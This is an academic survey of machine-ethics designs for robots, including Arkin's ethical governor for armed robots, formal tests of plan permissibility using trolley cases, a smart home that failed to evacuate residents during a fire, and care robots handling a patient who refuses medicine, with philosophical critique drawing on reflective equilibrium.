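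The patients, the residents and the people in the taxi all seem to have the same claim not to be killed, but the governor treats only the patients' safety as a constraint. The residents are safe because the harm to them would be too great for a target of this importance, and they could lose that protection if the target were more important. In the prototype's hypothetical settings, a target in the lowest of five grades of importance justifies no collateral damage, while one in the highest justifies even a high level of it.

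Arkin's ethical governor follows the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but allow attacks that foreseeably kill some of them if the deaths are unintended and proportionate. Arkin and colleagues rely on the doctrine of double effect. In their account, killing innocent people is always wrong but may be excusable when nobody intended it.

If the deaths are wrong even when excusable, the army seems to owe something to the victims' families. The adaptor comes closest to accounting for this, but it responds more to errors in prediction than to infringements of rights. Its own assessment raises the guilt score only when the harm exceeds the prediction. If the robot correctly predicts that two people in the taxi will die, their deaths add nothing to the score unless someone criticises the attack.

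### Objections to the governor

All the later checks depend on whether the robot can tell combatants from civilians. Arkin and colleagues admit that existing technology could not do this in most situations when they wrote. They expect machines to become better at it than people eventually, because machines process information faster, carry more kinds of sensors and can draw on data from many vantage points. If the identification is uncertain, a robot could also gather more information before shooting.

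Better sensors would help the robot see whether someone is carrying a rifle, but they would help less where a person's status depends on intentions, as with a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals or a soldier who is trying to surrender. Such mistakes are serious because once the robot has classified the farmer as an enemy, the governor does not apply the rules that protect civilians to him.

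Proportionality raises a different problem, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Somebody has to grade the importance of each target and decide how much harm each grade justifies. A defender of the governor can reply that commanders already make such comparisons, usually without stating how many deaths they would accept, and that lawyers can inspect a written scale before the mission. A written scale is an advantage, but a human commander could use the same one. A grade assigned before the mission may also be out of date when the robot finds the target, for instance if a convoy has turned back.

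Some critics would object to the whole approach because obeying the law is not the same as respecting rights. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin defined an ethical robot as one that can comply with human ethical and social norms, in some cases in accordance with international law. But the laws of war apply equally to both sides, regardless of which is justified in fighting. An army that invades a peaceful country could send robots that obey every prohibition, and they would still kill people who had done nothing to lose their right to life.

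The best reply is that opposing armies have at least agreed to these laws, whereas an engineer's own theory of rights would have no authority over anyone. Tolmeijer and colleagues also consider law a suitable source of restrictions for weapons, but point out that it omits most of everyday morality. The armies' agreement is a good argument for treating legal prohibitions as a minimum, but it does not establish Arkin and colleagues' larger claims that the governor ensures respect for civilians' fundamental rights and that a robot which strictly obeys the law thereby exhibits compassion.

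### MoralDM and other early hybrids

Tolmeijer and colleagues place Arkin's design among the six hybrids in their survey that rank duties above consequences. Another is MoralDM, which Dehghani and colleagues published in 2008. MoralDM translates a description of a case into formal logic and checks whether the case involves a sacred value, something people refuse to trade for other goods. If it does, MoralDM decides by rules; otherwise, it chooses the option with the highest utility.

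MoralDM uses either rules or a calculation of consequences, depending on the case, while the governor applies both to every attack that reaches the last check. If MoralDM's designers had listed civilian lives as a sacred value, the program would have decided the case by its rules, without calculating whether attacking the convoy justified the deaths of the people in the taxi.

A health-care design by Pontier and Hoorn is the one hybrid with the opposite ranking. It weights the duties to respect autonomy, do good and avoid harm, and includes them in a calculation of expected utility, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any duty.

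Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that in a ranked system the lower theory may recommend something that the higher one forbids. Arkin's prototype guards against this by rechecking the prohibitions for each attack option in its proportionality search. Tolmeijer and colleagues also explain that their category of deontological designs does not separate duties centred on the agent from the rights of the people affected. The six-to-one count therefore shows that designers preferred to put rules first, but not that they were trying to protect rights.

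*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* and the combined rescue agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, from 2025 and 2026, still combine the two kinds of ethics in this order. These designs concern software agents and a simulated vehicle, so they do not show whether an armed robot could recognise the facts on which its prohibitions depend.

### Choosing between ethical frameworks

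Arkin later turned to robots that help people at home, where no treaty lists what a robot may do. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner ask whether respecting rights matters more than good outcomes, and whether the answer depends on the circumstances. They propose a robot that applies several theories, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's prima facie duties. When the theories disagree, a model of moral emotions such as guilt and empathy helps determine which one the robot follows.

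They planned to judge the robot by whether ethics experts would endorse its actions and whether it behaved as an average person would. A robot could meet one standard and fail the other. Tolmeijer and colleagues see problems with both, since experts disagree on fundamental questions and popular opinion has been badly wrong, as when large parts of the world accepted slavery.

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two situations in which deceiving someone might be kind. In one, a robot teaches an older adult to sort pills and could offer false encouragement. In the other, it plays a board game with a child and could let the child win. The researchers asked the public for their own opinions, and asked the experts what each of five ethical theories would recommend.

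When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public was significantly less willing to accept deception about the pills than in the game. The experts' answers showed the same difference for four of the five theories, but not for social justice theory. When each learner had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only for the ethics of care, which centres on people's relationships and needs. Chen and colleagues suggest that deception about pills may seem worse because mistakes in sorting them can have serious consequences.

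The expert results are weaker than they look. The analysis left out "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' answers about pills and 38% of those about the game. The Kantian result has a p-value of 0.0323, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six sets of answers. It is also odd that Kantian ethics should distinguish the cases, since Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner describe Kantians as treating the duty not to lie as absolute. Perhaps some experts did not regard losing on purpose as a lie.

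The surveys also do not measure either standard directly. An expert who reports what Kant's theory implies may think the theory is mistaken, and people's opinions about deceiving a patient may differ from what they would do with an upset patient in front of them.

Chen, Arkin and colleagues turned the survey answers into a design for the pill-sorting robot in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. A researcher chooses in advance whether the robot follows an ethical theory or public opinion. The robot notes whether the adult's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the adult is calm or frustrated, and looks up the closest case. It then chooses at random between honesty and deception, with probabilities taken from the survey, so if 30% of the answers for that case favoured deception, the robot would deceive the adult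 about 30% of the time. The team left moral emotions for later work and had not yet tested the design on physical robots.

The random choice does not seem to respect anyone's rights. If the adult has a right to the truth about her pills, the robot needs a strong reason to mislead her, and approval from some survey respondents is not such a reason.

*Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* argues for using several ethical theories because no single one seems to capture the diversity of human ethical decisions. That may be true of how people decide, but it does not settle which theory should guide the robot when the theories conflict. In the 2022 design, the researcher chooses the theory.

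The surveys could be more useful as a starting point for reflective equilibrium. If the pills seem different because mistakes with them are dangerous, this suggests the principle that a robot should not mislead people about matters where a mistake could seriously harm them. A committee could test the principle on new cases, such as false encouragement for someone learning to walk again after a fall. The case-based robot has no such step, because it stores people's answers without any principle that could correct them.

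## Checking plans for harm used as a means

Arkin's governor checks one attack at a time. Some plans make sense only as a whole, because an early step that makes things worse may prepare for a later one that makes them much better. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends moral tests from single actions to whole plans. One of these tests rules out plans that use harm as a means. This matters for rights because someone whose injury serves another person's goal can complain of having been used.

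### Definitions of a permissible plan

Lindner and colleagues start from the usual planning model of facts, actions, an initial state and a goal. They add events that happen at set times whatever the robot does, such as the movement of a runaway trolley. The modeller gives every action and fact a number, u, which is negative for those that are morally bad, zero for those that are neutral and positive for those that are good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it.

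In the table, π is a plan of actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁, and sₙ is its final state. A harm is a fact h with u(h) < 0 that holds in sₙ.

| Test | A plan passes if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i |
| Utilitarian | The robot could not reach a better state | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′ |
| Do-no-harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not avoid any harm | For every harm h and every π′ formed by leaving actions out of π, h holds in the final state of π′ |
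| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any of the harms | For every harm h and every alternative plan π′, h holds in the final state of π′ |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harm is a means to the goal | For every harm h and every goal fact g, h is not a means to g |

Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, since there are no actions to leave out. It fails the Asimovian test if the robot could have prevented a harm. Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, because leaving out actions is one way to make an alternative plan.

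The do-no-harm test covers every possible selection of actions, so it is stricter than comparing the plan with doing nothing. Suppose a plan removes an initial harm and later brings it back. Nobody ends up worse off than before, but the plan fails the test because leaving out the later action would have prevented the harm from returning.

The test checks only the final state, so it permits a robot to injure someone if the injury heals by then. Lindner and colleagues point out that a modeller can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes true when someone is hurt and stays true afterwards. A designer who cares about rights would need such facts, since breaking someone's arm infringes a right even if the arm heals.

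### Testing whether a harm is a means

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means by deleting it from the effects of the plan's actions, leaving everything else in place, and tracing what would happen. If the goal no longer comes about, the harm was a means. More exactly, h is a means to a goal fact g if g holds in sₙ and there is some set of actions in the plan such that deleting h from their effects leads to a final state without g. Any later action that the deletion makes impossible is skipped.

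Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had already formalised the doctrine and sketched how to apply it to planning. An earlier version of Lindner and colleagues' paper reports their definition: one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first and a later action produces the second. This gives an odd result when a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and then Alice. The robot can serve Bob only if he wants tea, and it serves Alice afterwards, so Bob's wanting tea counts as a means to Alice getting hers. The deletion test avoids this mistake because Alice would still get her tea if Bob had never wanted any.

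The definition refers to some set of actions because deleting an effect from just one action, or from all of them, can fail to show that the effect was a means. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, deleting the light from either one leaves the room bright. Only deleting both shows that the goal depended on light. But if a plan presses a lamp's toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it.

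The principle of double effect combines this test with four other conditions. A plan is permissible if:

1. It passes the deontological test.
2. At least one goal fact is good: u(g) > 0 for some g.
3. No goal fact is bad: u(g) ≥ 0 for every g.
4. It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test.
5. The final state is good overall: u(sₙ) > 0.

The last condition doesn't require the robot to choose the least harmful plan, so a rescue that kills two people as a side effect could pass even if another rescue would kill only one. Arkin's governor is stricter here because it looks for the least harmful option.

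The total also includes facts that the plan doesn't affect. If each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, a plan that saves one person and kills five as a side effect scores −4 and fails. Counting ten more people who are safe at home raises the score to 6, and the plan passes. A designer could avoid this by comparing the final state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

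### The switch and footbridge cases

Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Many people think that pulling the lever is permissible but pushing the man is wrong.

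In both models, the goal is for the five to survive. Their survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Acting therefore leads to a total of 4 in both models, and doing nothing leads to −4. The modeller gives pulling the lever a value of 0 and pushing the man a value of −1.

| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
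|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Does not apply |

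The double-effect test applies only to plans that reach their goal, so it does not judge doing nothing, which does not save the five. If a designer applied it to inaction too, doing nothing would fail because its total is negative, and the footbridge case would have no permissible option. The Asimovian test already permits no option in either case, because every option leaves somebody dead whom another option would have saved.

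The deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests all match the common verdicts, but for different reasons. In the switch case, the five still survive if the man's death is deleted from the model, because the trolley has already left their track. In the footbridge case, the push's only effect is the single fact that the man is dead on the track. Deleting that fact leaves him on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so the harm was a means of saving them.

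This result depends on how the modeller described the push. If the model had separate facts for the man's position and his death, deleting only the death would leave him alive on the track, where he would still stop the trolley. His death would then no longer count as a means, and the push would pass the do-no-instrumental-harm test. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, where almost any harm seems to become a side effect if someone describes the means narrowly enough. Double effect would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller had given pushing a value of −1.

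The deontological test in these models depends only on the sign of the value assigned to an action, so an action worth −1 is as firmly forbidden as one worth −1,000. Lindner and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of sign to the modeller and do not require it to fit the action's effects. The model does not represent the man's claim not to be pushed, so his volunteering would make no difference unless the modeller added a separate action for pushing a volunteer. The test can enforce a right that somebody has already identified, but it would enforce a taboo or a modeller's mistake in the same way.

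### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how much computing each test requires as plans and models grow. The deontological test needs little computing because a program only has to look up the value of each action once. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests are co-NP-complete, which means they are at least as hard as any other problem in the class co-NP. In this class, every "no" answer has a short proof. A program can show that a plan fails the do-no-harm test by naming one harm and one selection of actions whose omission would avoid it. Showing that a plan passes may require ruling out every selection, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. No known method solves co-NP-complete problems quickly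 in every case.

The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe the hardest of these are harder than anything in co-NP. A plan that fails one of these tests may have no short proof of failure, because the better alternative may take an enormous number of steps.

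The proof for the utilitarian test shows that checking a plan can be as hard as planning. It starts with any planning problem and adds two actions. One earns 1 point immediately. The other also earns 1 point but becomes available only once the original goal holds. A plan that collects only the immediate point is permissible only if no plan can earn 2 points, which is true only if the original problem has no solution. A program that could always check this plan quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

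These results seem to contradict Winfield's view that consequences are easier to build into a robot than duties. But Winfield's engine predicted only a few seconds ahead, whereas the utilitarian test compares a plan with every state the robot could reach. The deontological test also needs little computation partly because the modeller has already judged each action morally by giving it a sign.

The results describe the worst case, so a robot may still check a short household plan in an instant. With a harder plan, it may run out of time before it finds an objection, which does not show that the plan is permissible. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the robot should carry out a plan it has not finished checking. Waiting is safer when the robot is tidying a room, but it could be fatal when someone has to be rescued from a fire.

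### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that controlled its own lights and followed the principle of double effect. When they modelled a fire at night, they expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents. The system had no trouble finishing its calculations, but it did not evacuate the residents.

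The model contains a simple chain of causes. Turning on the lights lets people see, and people who can see will leave when the home tells them to evacuate, which makes them safe. The designers gave safety a value of 10. They gave lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The home can do either action, both or neither:

| Option | Are the residents safe? | Total value | Main obstacle under double effect |
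|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Lights only | No | −1 | The total is not positive |
| Evacuation attempt only | No, because they cannot see | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Both | Yes | 9 | A bad effect is a means to a good one |

The residents could not leave if the lights were off, so the lights being on, a fact with a negative value, is a means to their safety. This rules out the only option that saves them, and none of the others passes either. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which studies how much computation moral theories require, describes this as a general risk of firm rules. Rules reduce the number of plans a robot has to consider, but adding more people to the model or planning further ahead creates more ways to break a rule, and sometimes leaves no permissible plan.

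Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. Each line of the model looks reasonable. Most people would agree that lights use resources and that nobody should do harm as a means to something good, but they might well not notice that these two claims together rule out an evacuation at night.

The same problem could affect newer tools for writing moral rules. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model uses broad principles such as privacy to propose rules for a planner, and a person reviews and ranks them. This should save work, but someone reading the rules one at a time could miss a conflict that appears only when the planner combines them.

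### Looking for a repair

Everyone presumably agrees that the home should evacuate its residents. If they keep that judgment, they have to revise something else, and looking for a revision that also fits their other judgments is a small exercise in reflective equilibrium. Dennis says that the researchers who wrote an earlier paper on the system could not agree on a solution.

The quickest fix is to change the value of the lights from −1 to 0. The home would then evacuate, but its planner would no longer favor saving electricity on an ordinary night.

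Dennis and Fisher now lean towards a more careful version that treats the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on and attaches the −1 to that. The light would guide people out just as well if it used no power, so the use of electricity becomes a side effect. Double effect also requires at least one intended consequence with a positive value. The simplified model they published lists the lights being on and people leaving the house as intended, but not people being safe. If facts without a stated value count as zero, it seems the designers would have to list safety as intended too.

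Separating the harm from its cause describes the lights accurately, but it also excuses the push in the footbridge case. The man would stop the trolley just as well if he survived, so his death is also a further consequence of his being on the track. A designer who separates the two in only one of these cases has to explain why, and the deletion test does not provide a reason.

Another option is to change the principle so that a bad means is acceptable when the benefit is at least ten times as large as the harm. This permits the evacuation, where the benefit is 10 points and the harm is 1, and forbids pushing one man to save five. But it would also permit pushing him to save ten, which many people who object to pushing him to save five would still reject.

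The designers could instead change what counts as harm. Using electricity costs money but injures nobody, so it could count towards the overall total without triggering the ban on harmful means. This fits the judgments about both the fire and the footbridge. But the revised principle forbids a smoke alarm, because the alarm saves people by startling them awake, and being startled is unpleasant.

In the alarm case, unlike the push, the person who suffers also benefits. This suggests a principle against using one person for the benefit of others without that person's consent. The principle allows the lights and the alarm. It forbids the push even if the model separates the man's position from his death, because the rescuer is still using his body. It also allows pulling the lever, since the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Nozick's argument about the separateness of persons,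 though disputed, gives the principle some support beyond these cases. To apply the principle, the planner would need information about who bears each harm, who benefits and who has consented, which a list of numbers attached to facts doesn't contain.

Dennis and Fisher recommend checking finished systems against specific scenarios where people are confident of the right answer. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would evacuate in every fire, by day or night. In earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, Dennis, Fisher and others ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to the aircraft and to property. They then checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if there was no empty field. These scenarios serve as considered judgments. Dennis and Fisher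 suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against the scenarios and report any conflict.

### Explaining why a plan fails

Designers can revise a model more easily if they know which part of it caused the verdict. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* builds on the work of Lindner and colleagues to generate reasons for a verdict. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to make the plan impermissible, but the robot has to avoid both to make it permissible. The program can therefore report either a single reason for the verdict or everything that would have to change. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives an example in which the whole explanation is that lying is bad.

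Users can also ask why the robot chose one plan rather than another. Suppose a railway conductor asks why the planner didn't pull the lever. The program looks for a plan that pulls the lever and still satisfies the do-no-harm principle. When it finds none, it drops the principle, finds a plan that pulls the lever, and reports that doing so would cause one person's death. The conductor can then ask for the utilitarian verdict and compare it with the do-no-harm result.

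The program can also generate plans that satisfy a principle from the start. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) evaluated several ways of doing this for the do-no-harm principle. The explanation program uses a simpler definition of harm than Lindner and colleagues did. Under this definition, a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This avoids checking every selection of actions, but it also counts harm that would have happened anyway as caused by the robot.

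The researchers tested whether the explanations help by recruiting 300 people online. They analysed 245 responses, excluding those from people who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the switch case with a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm explanation, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought it significantly more likely that the robot would approve of the push than people who had read either of the others. The researchers found no significant advantage for explanations that also described the alternative.

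The explanations clearly influenced the predictions, but the deontological one was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Participants had to supply the idea that pushing someone is inherently bad, which they could do because most people share it. They might find it much harder to guess that lights count as bad in a smart home's planning. The program also does not yet cover double effect, so it could not have explained the failed evacuation.

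### Values that apply throughout a plan

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, the source of the blood-delivery robot, deals differently with harm that has healed by the end of a plan. It states values in linear temporal logic, which can describe a whole sequence of states. For example, the value G ¬injured, where G means "at every moment from now on", requires that nobody be injured at any point, so a plan that injures someone violates it even if the person later recovers. The logic can also express rules about order, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

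A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time by tracing both and checking each value in order of priority. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* also shows that finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is finding out whether any plan satisfies all the values. A robot may therefore be able to determine quickly which of two plans is better without knowing whether a better one exists. The comparison is easy to explain because a single value, or a single set of values, always decides it.

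Each value is either satisfied or not, so the system cannot easily represent partial success. The value G ¬injured treats a bruise and a broken neck the same unless the designer lists them separately. It also does not specify who caused the injury. This omission does not matter in the hospital example because only the robot's horn can make the facts "annoyed" and "dangerous" true.

### One rule as a duty or a cost

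The smart home's designers could have avoided their problem by treating electricity purely as a cost. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) tests the same rule as a duty and as a cost. The rule is that a simulated robot patrolling the edge of a maritime warehouse should avoid entering any square a person occupies. As a duty, the rule removes those squares from the planner's options, while as a cost it adds a penalty to the length of any route through them.

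In a simple example, going around a person costs 4 and going straight through costs 2 plus the penalty, so the robot goes through if the penalty is 1 and around if it is 3. On a full patrol, the penalty needed to make the robot avoid people depends on the layout. In the "consensus" scenario, where avoiding people is easy, a penalty above 4 is enough. In the "dilemma" scenario, where avoiding people requires a long detour, the penalty has to be above 8 and the robot must have enough time.

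Jones and Wray also let the robot reconsider how it applies the rule. If the duty leaves no workable plan, the robot may disturb one person, and then one more if necessary. If the penalty is 4 or less and the robot has time to spare, it raises the penalty to 5 and plans again. The last column of the table shows how many steps the program took.

| Scenario | Form of the rule | People avoided | Patrol completed | Steps |
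|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Duty | Yes | Yes | 5,055 |
| Consensus | Penalty of 2 | No | Yes | 587 |
| Consensus | Penalty of 9 | Yes | Yes | 5,915 |
| Consensus | Penalty of 2, reconsidered | Yes | Yes | 6,928 |
| Dilemma | Duty | Yes, by not moving | No | 3,639 |
| Dilemma | Penalty of 5 | No | Yes | 1,448 |
| Dilemma | Penalty of 9 | No | Yes | 14,654 |
| Dilemma | Duty, relaxed | No | Yes | 3,913 |

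In the consensus scenario, the planner reached the same result with the duty as with a penalty of 9, but it took about 15% fewer steps with the duty because it never considered routes through people. In the dilemma scenario, the duty left the robot with no acceptable route, so it stayed where it was. The penalty of 9 did not keep the robot away from people in this scenario, presumably because the detour would have exceeded the time limit.

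The two revised robots are more alike than the original ones, but they can still choose different routes. If there is time for a detour that costs 7 more than going through someone, the robot with the duty takes the detour, while the robot with the penalty of 5 goes through. Jones and Wray note that a robot can measure how much a barrel slows it down, but not how bad it is to disturb someone. They suggest that a robot that does not know this cost might treat the rule as a duty.

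That suggestion is reasonable if the robot can safely stand still when it finds no plan. Relaxing the duty is harder to defend in general. It puts finishing the patrol above leaving people undisturbed, which may be right when the duty is only a courtesy. But if the robot treated a ban on injuring people the same way, it would injure someone whenever it could not otherwise finish the patrol.

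## Care robots and the patient who refuses medicine

Jones and Wray's patrol robot could disturb people by driving through the squares where they stood. A care robot raises a harder problem because the person it is meant to help may refuse that help. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson made a case of this kind central to their work on machine ethics.

A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a patient to take at a particular time. It will make her slightly more comfortable, and missing it will do her no harm. The care system reminds her, and she says she doesn't want it. The system can notify the person who oversees her care, or it can do nothing further.

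### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons' systems, including EthEl and GenEth, treat a patient's refusal of medicine as a conflict between prima facie duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy (a person's capacity to make her own decisions). Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the method by scoring each option for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The option to notify scores (0, 1, −2) because it secures a small benefit but goes against the patient's decision. The option not to notify scores (0, −1, 2).

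A system that added up the scores would get −1 for notifying and 1 for not notifying. The Andersons instead have a program learn how the duties combine. Ethicists score the options in a range of cases and give a verdict on each case, and the program looks for a rule that fits all the verdicts. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules people can read. The Andersons took their verdict for the comfort case, that the system should not notify, from a book by the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

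Three invented training cases show how such a search can work. Each number in the table is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| If the patient misses the dose | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loses a little comfort | 0 | 2 | −4 | Don't notify |
| She becomes ill | 2 | 2 | −4 | Notify |
| She loses a large benefit | 0 | 4 | −4 | Notify |

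The program might start with the rule "always notify", which gets the comfort case wrong. It then looks for a condition that excludes this case but keeps at least one of the others. "Harm of at least 1" keeps the case of the patient who becomes ill. The program then adds the alternative "or benefit of at least 3" to cover the last case, so the rule fits all three verdicts.

A rule that required harm of at least 2 would fit them equally well. The two rules give different results for a patient who will have a brief headache if she misses the dose, for whom the differences might be 1, 2 and −4. DeGrazia and Millum point out in *Methodology*, a chapter on how to reason in bioethics, that more than one theory will always be consistent with any set of moral judgments. The ethicists would have to judge the headache case before the program could choose between the rules.

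The autonomy difference is also the same in all three cases, so the program has learned nothing about autonomy and would treat a confused patient exactly like one who had thought the matter through. The Andersons' own training cases evidently varied more. According to Hooker and Kim, their system learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a great benefit. Under this rule, a fully autonomous refusal gives the worker no reason to step in, however much harm will follow, so the rule is much closer to a right to refuse than a score of 2 for autonomy suggests.

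### Do the verdicts ever change?

Hooker and Kim describe the Andersons' system as seeking an equilibrium that covers all the verdicts its designers assume to be correct. In reflective equilibrium, both the principle and the verdicts can change, but a program that takes the verdicts as fixed can change only the principle.

Suppose that the ill patient in the table had made a fully autonomous decision, and that notifying a nurse counts as challenging it. The rule about autonomous decisions then does not support the verdict that the system should notify the nurse. Ethicists who found the rule convincing might conclude that their verdict was mistaken. The learning program could not revise the verdict, because it would discard any rule that did not fit it.

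The Andersons started from verdicts because they followed W. D. Ross, who regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as "the data of ethics", comparable to the observations that a science rests on. But scientists throw out readings from a faulty instrument, and reflective equilibrium likewise begins only with considered judgments.

A program of this kind can still help people find verdicts they should reconsider. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. For example, ethicists might want the system to stay silent about one patient who declines a comfort dose, but to notify the overseer about another who declines it because the night staff were rude to him. The ethicists must then change a verdict, change a score or add a duty that separates the cases, perhaps a duty to report poor care. The ethicists, not the program, move towards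 reflective equilibrium by working out which change is best.

The ethicists can change the scores, so one who dislikes an answer could raise the score for autonomy from 2 to 3 and get a different answer without giving a reason. DeGrazia and Millum call an adjustment ad hoc if it deals with the troublesome case and has almost no implications for others. To avoid ad hoc changes, the ethicists could apply the new score to every similar refusal and check whether they still accept the results.

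Testing the finished rule against other ethicists' verdicts on new cases would show how well it predicts expert opinion, but not whether the experts are right.

### Can anyone trust these intuitions?

Hooker and Kim object to building machine ethics on intuitions, the verdicts that people find plausible without having argued for them. They point to experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation changed people's verdicts, and they doubt that ethicists do better than anyone else. Their support for this last point is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite covers how consistently ethicists act on their beliefs, not how good their intuitions are. An ethicist with good judgment may believe that eating meat is wrong but lack the self-control to avoid it.

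DeGrazia and Millum describe more direct evidence from a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of cases about double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether people deserve more blame when their actions happen to turn out badly). The order of the cases significantly affected the participants' judgments. If the same thing happens with medical cases, an ethicist who has just read about a patient who died after refusing insulin might be more willing to report a refused comfort dose. The Andersons' program would then learn a rule that depended partly on the order in which the ethicist read the cases.

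Joshua Greene and colleagues found that people's verdicts on trolley cases depend heavily on whether the agent uses personal force, as when he pushes a man off a bridge instead of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. They argue that this difference does not matter morally, so the verdicts deserve little trust. Peter Singer goes further and sees little point in designing a moral theory to match judgments that stem from our evolutionary past.

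DeGrazia and Millum welcome such findings as a reason to drop particular judgments. But they argue that using the findings requires a moral judgment too, such as that the order of the cases or the use of force is irrelevant. They add that bioethicists mostly do not rely on gut reactions. In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to a policy and nobody speaks. Readers who agree that silence can amount to consent are recognising a principle they already use.

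This is a good defence of the method, but it applies only to people who check their judgments. The Andersons' ethicists could judge the same cases again some weeks later, in a different order, and drop any verdict that changed. DeGrazia and Millum also claim less for the method than its critics suppose. They present it as a way to work out what to say about difficult questions given what people already believe, and they do not promise that it leads to moral truth or universal agreement.

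Hooker and Kim also argue that relying on intuition defeats the purpose of machine ethics. Engineers develop automated cars partly because human error causes many accidents, so it seems odd to give machines human moral judgment. But most of those errors presumably come from tiredness, distraction or slow reactions. They do not show that people with time to think are bad at judging how a car or a care robot should behave.

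A more practical difficulty arises when ethicists disagree. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. The medicine case supports their objection, because the obvious way for the system to leave the decision to a person is to notify the overseer, which is one of the two options in dispute.

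### Holding well-being and rights together

Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with Kantian principles. DeGrazia and Millum keep the intuitions and use reflective equilibrium to develop a general theory of bioethics. The theory's two basic values are well-being and respect for people and other beings who have rights. Neither value is supreme, and it has no simple procedure for settling conflicts between them.

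They reserve the word "right" for claims that ordinarily hold even when overriding them would serve the common good. But they think nearly all such constraints have thresholds beyond which they can be overridden. A justified quarantine, for instance, overrides a person's right to move about in public. They judge, however, that no amount of useful medical knowledge could justify an experiment that put young children at high risk of death with no compensating medical benefit to them. They defend each verdict by claiming that it makes the whole set of norms more plausible and coherent than the opposite verdict would.

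Competent adults also have rights over their own bodies, including the right to refuse treatment. On this account, someone acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands enough about what she is doing, is sufficiently free from other people's control, and could decide based on her own values, even if she has not actually reflected on them. If someone cannot act autonomously, such as a young child, others may restrict her for her own good when the benefits outweigh the harms.

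Under the theory, the right response to a refused dose depends on whether the patient is competent. If she is, she is exercising a right when she refuses. If severe dementia prevents her from understanding what the medicine is for, her carers may weigh its benefits against her distress. A small gain in comfort might then justify gentle pressure, but the same gain would not justify pressuring a competent patient.

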